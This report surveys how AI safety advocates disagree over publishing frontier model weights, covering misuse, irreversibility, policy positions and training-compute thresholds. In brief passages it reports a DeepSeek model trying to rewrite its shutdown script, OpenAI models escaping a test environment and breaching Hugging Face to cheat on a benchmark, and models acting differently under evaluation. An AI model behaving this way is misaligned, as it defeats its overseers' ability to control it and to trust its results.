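# The dispute among AI safety advocates over releasing frontier model weights

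## What an open-weight release is and why safety advocates disagree about it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stay on the company's machines, and people use them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Since 2023, though, developers in the United States, China and Europe have published the parameters of steadily more capable models. People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether anyone should publish the parameters of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. Some oppose all such releases, others accept them if the model stays below some level of danger, and a few expect open models to become dangerous but would rather spend their effort elsewhere. Because they share this fear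 of catastrophe, they disagree mostly about facts, forecasts and which fights a small movement has the resources to take on.

### What the weights are and what a downloader can do

A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they hold much of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on one ordinary external hard drive.

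Training a model's weights takes a great deal of computing, but copying them takes almost none, so a release gives others the result of training without their having to pay for it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million and cited projections that it would rise to $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years.

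Anyone with the weights can run the model without anyone else seeing their requests. They can also study its internals, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on examples they choose. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise its records, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for malware. Seger and colleagues judged that the knowledge from a graduate-level machine learning course would be enough to do this. They thought adding a dangerous skill would be harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data and more computing power.

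Hardware limits who can do this at home, but less than one might expect. Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* that Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model Meta published in October 2026, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. People without the machines can rent them. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through one marketplace.

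### What a closed provider can do that a publisher of weights cannot

After launching a closed model, a company can still watch how people use it, refuse particular requests, fix faults, and withdraw it.

Anthropic, for instance, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down an account. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, points out that a downloaded model has no such filters and no account to close. The company keeps some oversight even of fine-tuning through an API, because it can inspect the training examples a customer sends in.

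Only some of a model's safeguards are built into its weights. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and a released copy keeps those refusals until someone fine-tunes them away. Other safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers that check the model's inputs and outputs. These are left out of the release or included only as an optional extra. Seger and colleagues note that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. A November 2026 test by the safety organisation Concordia AI gives some idea of how much these separate safeguards can matter. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's guardrails and in 40% without them, which is how people who download a model's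 weights receive it.

When the provider of a closed model fixes a fault, every user gets the fixed version. A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it, and people exploiting the fault have good reason to keep the old one.

Closed models are easier to withdraw than open-weight ones. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes US export restrictions in June 2026 as an effective ban on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest closed model. The government had to deal with only one company, which held the only authorised copies. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though the model was eventually pulled, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

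None of this makes a closed model safe. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and open weights have helped them do it. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that also broke the refusals of GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Closed weights can also leak, but until they do, the provider can respond after something goes wrong.

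### Open weights and open-source software

People often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software that means more than a free download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight release as one that contains the trained weights, and an open-source release as one that adds the training data and code so that others can replicate the model. Few of the best-known open models meet the open-source definition. Many also have licences that discriminate between users, which traditional open-source licences do not. Meta's Llama 2 licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to models.

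The licence hardly matters for safety, because its terms will not deter someone planning an attack and are weakly enforced even against other users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

Both sides argue from the comparison with open-source software, which has a good security record, partly because many people read the code, find bugs and fix them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, expects the same of AI. Seger and colleagues doubt that the experience carries over. Finding a safety flaw in a model is slow and expensive, the fix is often unclear even when the flaw is known, and nobody can ensure that the fix reaches the copies already in use. They seem to be right about repair, because a programmer can correct a faulty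 line of code, but there is no equivalent line among 2.8 trillion weights. This doesn't settle whether outside scrutiny still does enough good to be worth the risk.

### Misuse, loss of control and marginal risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang might download a model, remove its refusals and have it search a hospital's network for a way in. Most official and corporate discussion of open weights is about misuse, above all cyberattacks and biological weapons.

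Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways people cannot stop, with AI takeover as the extreme case. A mild precursor occurred in July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, to cheat on a benchmark. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the attack and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its models were behind it. These were a closed company's internal models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the incident. But OpenAI could at least switch its own models off, whereas nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

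Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. A release would add a great deal of marginal risk if the model could coach a novice through the laboratory steps that textbooks leave out, but none if it could only recite facts available in a public library, such as how anthrax spreads.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has tried to build a release rule on this idea. The rule appears in a policy summary of 3 December 2026, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) ("DeepSeek sets out for the first time when it will not open-source"), on the Chinese news site 观察者网. If a new model falls short of the strongest open-weight model in a given area of risk, DeepSeek may publish the weights after routine evaluation. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek must analyse it further before publishing. If it reaches the level of the frontier reference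 models, DeepSeek will not publish without a documented margin of safety. The file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, so its standing is unclear.

Any rule that judges a release by the risk it adds to what is already available has a weakness. Each strong release raises the baseline and makes the next one look harmless by comparison, so a long series of small marginal risks can add up to a large total that no single publisher is accountable for.

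### The reasons on each side

Safety advocates who oppose release repeatedly raise three objections. The first is that release cannot be undone. Hardly anyone disputes this. Anthropic says it in its July 2026 statement on open weights, and the signatories of the letter on Microsoft's site concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. The dispute is over how much weight to give this objection.

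The second objection is that releases spread know-how. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published K3 with a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. The more groups that can build such models, the harder it is to get them all to stop.

The third is that releases speed up AI progress by giving other developers a free starting point and pressuring the leaders to move faster. This is the most contested of the three. Dean Ball of OpenAI has claimed the opposite, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", in a post quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. They could plausibly slow progress if they hold down what closed companies can charge, as Patience argues, because those companies would then have less revenue to spend on the next training run.

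The argument for release most closely tied to safety work is that it enables outside research. Academics and small groups can inspect, alter and test a downloaded model in ways that an API does not allow. Seger and colleagues accept this benefit but think much of it could come at less risk from structured access, in which a developer lets chosen researchers study or modify a model without publishing it.

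Another argument for release is public awareness. People take AI more seriously when they can see for themselves what it does, and a legislature can easily ignore a capability that exists only inside three or four companies. NTIA's *Recommendations*, which came out of a US government consultation, makes the related argument that prohibiting releases would limit what researchers, regulators and civil society can learn about the technology.

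The last reason to release weights is to disperse power. If only a few companies or governments hold the strongest AI, they may dominate everyone else, and some people fear that outcome about as much as they fear the technology. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper that urged caution about releases, now calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

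Another reason some advocates tolerate open weights is that they see the main danger elsewhere. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open models, argues that the urgent threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI. danielms expects this to happen inside the leading companies, whose internal systems are well ahead of any downloadable model. The remedy would then be to stop frontier development, which does not require banning open weights. This argument depends largely on the closed companies keeping their lead. If open models caught up, the same fear of self-improvement would become a reason to oppose releasing them.

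### A short timeline

Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and its weights leaked about a week later. In July it published Llama 2 for general download, and on 29 September Holly Elmore, who went on to run PauseAI US, led a protest against the release outside Meta's San Francisco office. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public on open weights. It concluded that there was too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for later. DeepSeek's R1, a capable reasoning model, surprised the industry in January 2025, and OpenAI released an open-weight model of its own, gpt-oss, in August. In July 2026 the dispute became a central issue in US technology politics. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in the middle of the month. On the 24th, while officials in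 Washington were debating what to do about Chinese open models, a large part of the US technology industry signed the letter defending open weights. Moonshot published K3's weights on the 27th.

### The questions that divide the parties

Five questions run through the evidence.

- How dangerous are present models? If the best open model gives an attacker little that is new, accepting today's releases costs little. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that one of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, already poses a major cyberattack risk.
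- How long does the open-closed gap last, that is, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open one matching it? NTIA calls this the "policymaking runway", because it is the time governments have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities in July 2026, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.
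- Do open releases accelerate the frontier, or do they mostly help those behind it to catch up?
- Would a small disaster come before a large one? Anyone who hopes to restrict releases once they prove harmful is counting on a warning that people survive and act on. If the first serious harm were an engineered pandemic, the weights would already be everywhere.
- What does opposition cost politically? Safety advocates who campaign against open weights take on much of the technology industry, along with academics and small developers who might otherwise support them on other measures.

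## What each group has said it wants

Some groups oppose all frontier weight releases, whatever a model's test results. Others accept releases under certain conditions, are publicly neutral, or support open weights outright. Supporters include those who signed the industry letter on Microsoft's site. They argue that American leadership in AI depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model.

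The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI both want to halt frontier development altogether. MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that protests and lobbies for an international pause. Their main policy documents mostly cover who may train a model and contain little or nothing about who may download one. The closest thing to a demand for an end to all weight releases came from a protest in 2023.

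### A demand about weights and an argument about future models

The protesters Holly Elmore led to Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation of model weights", take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harm its models caused. The first demand made no exception for models that passed safety tests, so it amounted to blanket or near-blanket opposition to releasing weights, at least by Meta. Elmore argued that a model isn't safe if anyone can remove its safety measures, and that Meta's next models would have more dangerous capabilities than Llama 2.

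Some readers disagreed with Elmore's call to protest, including people worried about AI. Some replied that Meta's models trailed the leaders, so publishing them might help safety researchers more than it helped anyone else. A supporter of the protest answered that the important issue was the policy of sharing weights, which would carry over to stronger models. Another reader pointed out that Meta had also published a base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to remove. Elmore said she hadn't known this and would adjust her wording.

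A similar exchange took place elsewhere on LessWrong, the discussion site where Elmore had posted her call. A critic complained that safety advocates kept switching between the risks of existing systems and those of future ones, citing a researcher who seemed to claim that the release of Llama 2 had already harmed everyone on Earth by raising biological risk. The critic also found it very unclear which future systems the safety community would ever allow anyone to publish, and thought this uncertainty was much of what worried supporters of open weights. The reply was that safety advocates broadly agreed on a narrower claim, that releasing certain future frontier systems might raise risk unacceptably. That reasonably answers the complaint about existing systems, but it doesn't identify the future systems, and neither do most of the position documents since then.

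Elmore soon moved towards demanding a pause instead. She had found it harder than expected to get across the point about irreversible proliferation, even to knowledgeable people, and regarded weights as a one-off issue. She said she would probably limit her next several events to the demand for a pause, because people could support it for many different reasons.

### A condition that current models could meet and stronger ones might not

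In its March response to a US government consultation run by the NTIA, MIRI (2024) said developers should publish weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". MIRI believed that AI systems at the time likely posed no catastrophic risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough. It also acknowledged that restricting access has its own risks, because many more outside researchers can study an open model. It called this "an important consideration in favor of current models being made more open".

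MIRI conditionally accepted the release of weights for the models of early 2024, and even saw a reason to favour it. In its comment, it was much less accommodating about later models, because after a release users can bring out abilities that nobody saw in testing by finding better prompts, building software tools around a model, or fine-tuning it. A model could pass every test on the day its weights came out and become dangerous a year later, and by then nobody could recall it.

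MIRI described how a developer might become confident enough to publish a model, and treated misuse and loss of control separately. To test for misuse, an evaluator would try to get the model's help with a task such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible enhancement. If the evaluator got no meaningful help, and had good reason to think they had drawn out everything the model could do, the model might count as safe. The developer would have to repeat this for a range of dangers and let outside evaluators take part. MIRI said that a model that did give meaningful help should stay unpublished.

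Testing for loss of control is harder. A model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave differently than it would in use, and MIRI pointed to Claude 3 Opus, then a new Anthropic model, as a striking early sign of this. Researchers might instead examine a model's internals to show that it lacks an ability needed for some dangerous act, such as spotting security flaws in software. MIRI said nobody could yet do this. Even if they could, someone who downloaded the weights might fine-tune the missing ability into the model at a fraction of the original training cost.

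Together, these requirements would nearly prohibit releasing the weights of powerful models. MIRI reached a similar conclusion from Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies. Those policies rely on security measures and monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks, so MIRI argued that publishing the weights of a sufficiently powerful model would be inappropriate under them. However, it thought research on models that resist fine-tuning for harmful tasks was promising and might eventually make some models safe to release, provided they had no dangerous capabilities to begin with. For all other models, it wanted the government to invest in structured access.

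Quoting MIRI's sentence about irreversibility without the one about research access would therefore be misleading. MIRI opposed a rule under which developers publish by default and discover the consequences afterwards.

### Limiting training instead of release

By November 2025, MIRI's policy staff had drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). None of its fifteen articles bans publishing weights as such. The main provisions would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, put large clusters of AI chips under inspection, and outlaw research that would make general models much stronger or much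 cheaper to train. If the treaty worked, the question of whether to publish a new frontier model would mostly disappear, because nobody would be training one.

According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models that existed in mid-2025 had been trained with more computing power than the treaty would permit, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The drafters concede that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using the released models. They would instead cap further training of older models, reasoning that large modifications need enough chips for inspectors to notice. Someone with a downloaded model could keep running it and make small changes, but a company could not start a large new training run from it.

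The draft is stricter about know-how. Article VIII forbids governments that join to assist or share banned research, including by publishing or teaching it. Releasing only the weights of a permitted model would seem to fall outside this rule, because weights are not a research method. A release like Kimi K3's, which included a detailed technical report, could well break the rule if the report's methods were on the banned list.

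An appendix of measures that governments could start on now comes closer to a release rule, recommending that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights and evaluation, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such standards would have little point if no release could meet them, so the treaty's drafters, too, seem to accept some releases in the short term.

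Open weights may matter more to this plan than the draft's few references to them suggest. The drafters stress that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to police the use of models as well as their training, which the drafters expect to require more invasive controls. Inspectors could start with the developer's data centres if the model were closed, but if its weights were public, they would have to watch everyone with enough hardware to run a copy. One dangerous open release before the treaty took effect could therefore undo much of its value, and nothing in the fifteen articles would have prevented it.

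MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the treaty from May 2026, covers the limits on training, chips and research but doesn't mention released weights. This is weak evidence about MIRI's views, since any summary leaves things out, but it suggests that MIRI didn't think weights were among the points a new reader most needed to know.

PauseAI (2024) similarly calls for a treaty and an international agency, modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, which would have to approve large training runs and the deployment of models. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee their safety, and could deploy a model only once it had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI does not mention weights in the proposal, but publishing them is presumably a form of deployment. If so, a developer would need the agency's approval first, and PauseAI would be among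 the groups that accept release conditionally. Its condition is demanding, though, because it also warns against relying fully on model evaluations.

Two of PauseAI's other demands would affect open releases without naming them. One is that companies should be liable for crimes that people commit with their models. This would affect publishers of weights most, because they cannot see what users are doing or cut them off. The other is a limit on publishing training algorithms, and perhaps also techniques that make existing models run better, which PauseAI compares to existing bans on illegal pornography. PauseAI argues that training keeps getting cheaper, and that a good enough published method might one day let someone build a superintelligent model on consumer hardware. PauseAI and MIRI have both proposed restrictions on publishing methods that are more explicit than any they have proposed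 for weights.

The version of the proposal on PauseAI's site in May 2026 was dated 9 October 2024 and still set its threshold at GPT-4's level, which open-weight models passed long ago. Taken literally, it implies that nobody should have trained today's leading open models without a guarantee of safety, which is stricter than any rule about what to do with the weights afterwards. PauseAI's *FAQ* is milder. It says that current models are not an existential threat, expects the same of most of the next ones, and says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. But that answer responds to a question about GPT-4, so it is hard to know which models "current" now refers to.

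Elmore made her 2023 demand as the organiser of a single protest. She went on to run PauseAI US, which is separate from the international organisation that maintains the proposal, so her demand should not be treated as part of that proposal.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to opposing open frontier weights on principle. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, has a chapter on nonproliferation. According to a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open*, the chapter is about keeping both frontier models and large amounts of computing power away from weaker actors. Open weights would give those actors the model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. Limited computing power might hold back a rogue group that wanted to run thousands of copies, but it would do little to stop someone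 who only wanted clear instructions for a weapon and some help with laboratory errors, because that takes very little computing.

### Testing before release, with no stated pass mark

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in reply to accusations that it wanted a ban on open weights to protect its business. He published the reply three days after 77 organisations signed the industry letter, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026).

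Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not anyone published the weights. To address that risk, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

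To address misuse, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He accepted that open weights potentially carry a higher risk, but thought that whether they do, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". That position rules out both blanket opposition to open weights and the letter's assurances about them. He singled out the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

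The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, called it ambiguous in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and Amodei had left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. It seems that a position that was fairly relaxed in July could become close to opposition without any change in its wording. By September Anthropic was arguing that GLM-5.3, a published model, posed a major cyberattack risk, and it is difficult to see how that model could count as a public good under Amodei's definition.

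Özcan and colleagues, who work outside the industry, take a similar position. They propose tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment determining how open a model should be. They also found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. As a result, two groups can both endorse "release if safe" and still disagree about nearly every model.

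Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, thinks open frontier models can't be made safe. In the summer of 2026, he titled one section of TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that anyone can easily remove a released model's restrictions. Amodei, by contrast, thinks some training methods may make open models safer. Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line for finding and exploiting software flaws, within about a year. The world would then have to fix enough vulnerabilities in time or live with the consequences.

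But this is a claim about safety, and Mowshowitz separates it from the question of what to do. He allows that someone might judge an unsafe release to be worthwhile. He also thought an ally, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, overstated the case by writing that nobody could consistently support open source and believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially any mental task. Mowshowitz argues that a person can believe AGI is coming and still favour openness up to some threshold, either a fixed level of capability or a distance behind the closed frontier. He rules out publishing AGI itself. He doesn't specify the threshold, and he admits that the level at which open models become dangerous has turned out higher than he expected.

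The writer who used the harshest heading in the debate also accepts some releases conditionally. He differs from Amodei mainly because he is sure that sufficiently capable models will fail and that no later technique will change that.

### Expecting harm without campaigning

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected open-weight models to cause deaths but did not oppose their release. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt (2025) asked what would follow if developers published the weights of models that capable.

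Greenblatt expected open-weight releases at the level of capability he considered to cause many deaths a year, mostly from biological weapons. But he worries most about AI takeover, which could kill most or all of humanity, so even a small effect on that risk could outweigh the deaths from misuse. He thought open weights might reduce takeover risk by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He concluded that safety advocates should campaign neither for nor against releases at this level, and should press companies to be honest about the harm they expect. His neutrality applies only to that level of capability, and it depends on research and public awareness reducing takeover risk.

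Alexander is also neutral, for a more tactical reason. He doubts that open weights can last, but would rather wait for an early, limited harm to turn governments against them than use the movement's influence to try to ban them first. He was more hostile in 2016, when OpenAI planned to share its work openly. He and several others objected because they imagined that AI would consist of clever algorithms and that anyone who obtained them could become a frontier developer. Progress has since proved to require enormous computing power. He now thinks that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, which frightens him less.

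The treaty drafters at MIRI evidently find this less reassuring. They capped the further training of released models, which implies they think people could make those models significantly more capable. This is a factual disagreement, and how dangerous a given release is depends partly on who is right.

The table lists the safety advocates' positions roughly from most to least opposed to publishing weights.

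| Party | Date | What is opposed | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly Elmore's protest | September 2023 | Meta publishing model weights | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | Summer 2026 | Publishing AGI | Capability below a threshold he does not specify |
| MIRI | March 2024 | Releases that might do significant harm | Confidence that there will be no such harm |
| PauseAI | October 2024 | Training models stronger than GPT-4 without guaranteed safety; deploying dangerous ones | Presumably an international agency's approval; weights not mentioned |
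| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | Training above a compute limit; sharing banned research | None in the articles; an appendix proposes standards for CBRN risks |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Releasing highly capable models untested | Mandatory testing, with no stated pass mark |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | No campaign at the level where models help amateurs make weapons | None at that level |
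| Alexander | August 2026 | Nothing for now | None for now; expects a ban after a serious harm |

### How common each view is and who works on it

None of these documents shows how many people share its view. The treaty has four authors, who note that the people who gave them feedback do not necessarily endorse it. Greenblatt, Alexander and Mowshowitz each write for themselves. Most safety researchers have published nothing about open weights, and bloggers who choose to write about the subject probably hold stronger views on it than the average researcher.

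Alexander gives the best available description of the wider field. He reports that most AI safety organisations "have remained quietly neutral" and that he knows of none that makes opposing open weights the centrepiece of its activism. He says a few have proposed policies under which open weights could not exist, but that they treat this as collateral damage. PauseAI's proposal and the MIRI treaty fit that description well. Still, this is one well-connected insider's impression, and Alexander warns that he isn't fully up to date and asks readers to tell him of exceptions. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a similar impression and described the industry letter as "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist".

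A written position is also a poor guide to how an organisation spends its time. PauseAI's proposal did not change for at least nineteen months, while open-weight models became a central issue in Washington. Its organisers may think the demand for a pause already covers the subject, or they may not have got as far as updating the page. An organisation can endorse a policy in writing and never raise it with a legislator, so budgets, lobbying records and meeting schedules would be better evidence.

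In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI providers to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Mowshowitz supported the bill, even though he pointed out that nobody can build such a switch into an open-weight model and that the bill in effect exempts such models.

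## Which models count as frontier: training compute or measured capability

PauseAI, MIRI and the European Union have each published numerical limits for AI training, and some models that anyone can already download exceed one limit but not another. Someone who opposes "frontier" releases may mean models that took an enormous amount of computing to train, models that can do dangerous things, or models close to the best in the world. Whether a particular model counts as frontier can depend on which definition they use.

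### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and N is the number of active parameters. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

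N counts only active parameters because they determine how much computing each token takes. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", made of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. The total number of parameters still determines how much storage the model needs.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

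6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, its reasoning model. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta therefore used more than nine times as much compute as DeepSeek to train a weaker model.

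The approximation matches how regulators count training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission gives its training compute as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure the formula produces. In another example, the Commission starts from the hardware and converts 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so this figure implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed.

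Both methods need numbers that a developer may not disclose. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. But Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chip hours the main training run took, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pre-training in one article"). K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as the Kimi Team reported in *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 was trained on the same number of tokens, it would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold that both PauseAI and the EU use. With 16 trillion tokens, it would be at the threshold. Substantial training after the main run could also put it over.

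### Three open models and the written limits

PauseAI's proposed halt applies to models "more powerful than GPT-4". PauseAI counts a model as such if it has more than a trillion parameters, was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

Llama 3.1 405B is well over the compute threshold and roughly as capable as GPT-4. It scored 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 86.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. R1 is under both numerical thresholds, so it qualifies only under the capability criterion. PauseAI's proposal doesn't specify whether its parameter limit applies to total or active parameters. K3 has nearly three times the limit in total parameters but only about a tenth of it in active ones. The same ambiguity applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, according to genaiassembling's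 *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The compute criterion counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as more powerful than GPT-4. MIRI notes that GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, so the criterion includes GPT-4 itself. By 2025, about 30 models had passed the threshold.

The limits in MIRI's draft treaty are lower. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors to approve and monitor any run above 10²² FLOP. Models that predate the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the 10²⁴ limit, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit. K3 would have stayed under the limit only if it was trained on fewer than 1.6 trillion tokens, which is implausible for a model that size. By the drafters' estimates, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 also seems to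 have exceeded 10²³ FLOP, so making R1 would have been illegal even if V3 predated the treaty.

MIRI's draft treaty would have allowed Llama 2, the model that set off the 2023 protest outside Meta's office. Meta trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the draft, a company could train such a model with inspectors' approval, and nothing in the articles would stop it from publishing the weights.

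Crossing the EU's threshold, by contrast, brings extra duties but does not prohibit anything by itself. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover.

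| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Undisclosed |
| PauseAI: over 10¹² parameters | No | No | Yes, if the total counts |
| PauseAI and EU: over 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | Unknown, close to the line |
| PauseAI: capability beyond GPT-4 | Roughly level | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI: over 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

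A release limit of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B but allowed R1. A limit low enough to block R1, below 4 × 10²⁴, would also have blocked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used about 5 × 10²⁴.

### The case for counting computation

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will take before starting it, but nobody can do the same for the finished model's abilities. Scher and colleagues say they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system" but use compute because it is the measure available. PauseAI's third criterion has this problem, since someone would have to predict before training whether a model will exceed GPT-4.

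*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a global "pause button" for AI, adds that compute is objective and lets governments step in early. A model also cannot lower its FLOP count by behaving differently during an inspection. Compute is fairly easy to monitor where governments can inspect data centres, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. MIRI's treaty would allow people to keep up to 16 H100s, costing about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The drafters estimate that such a cluster would take around a week to perform 10²² operations, so it would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ban threshold.

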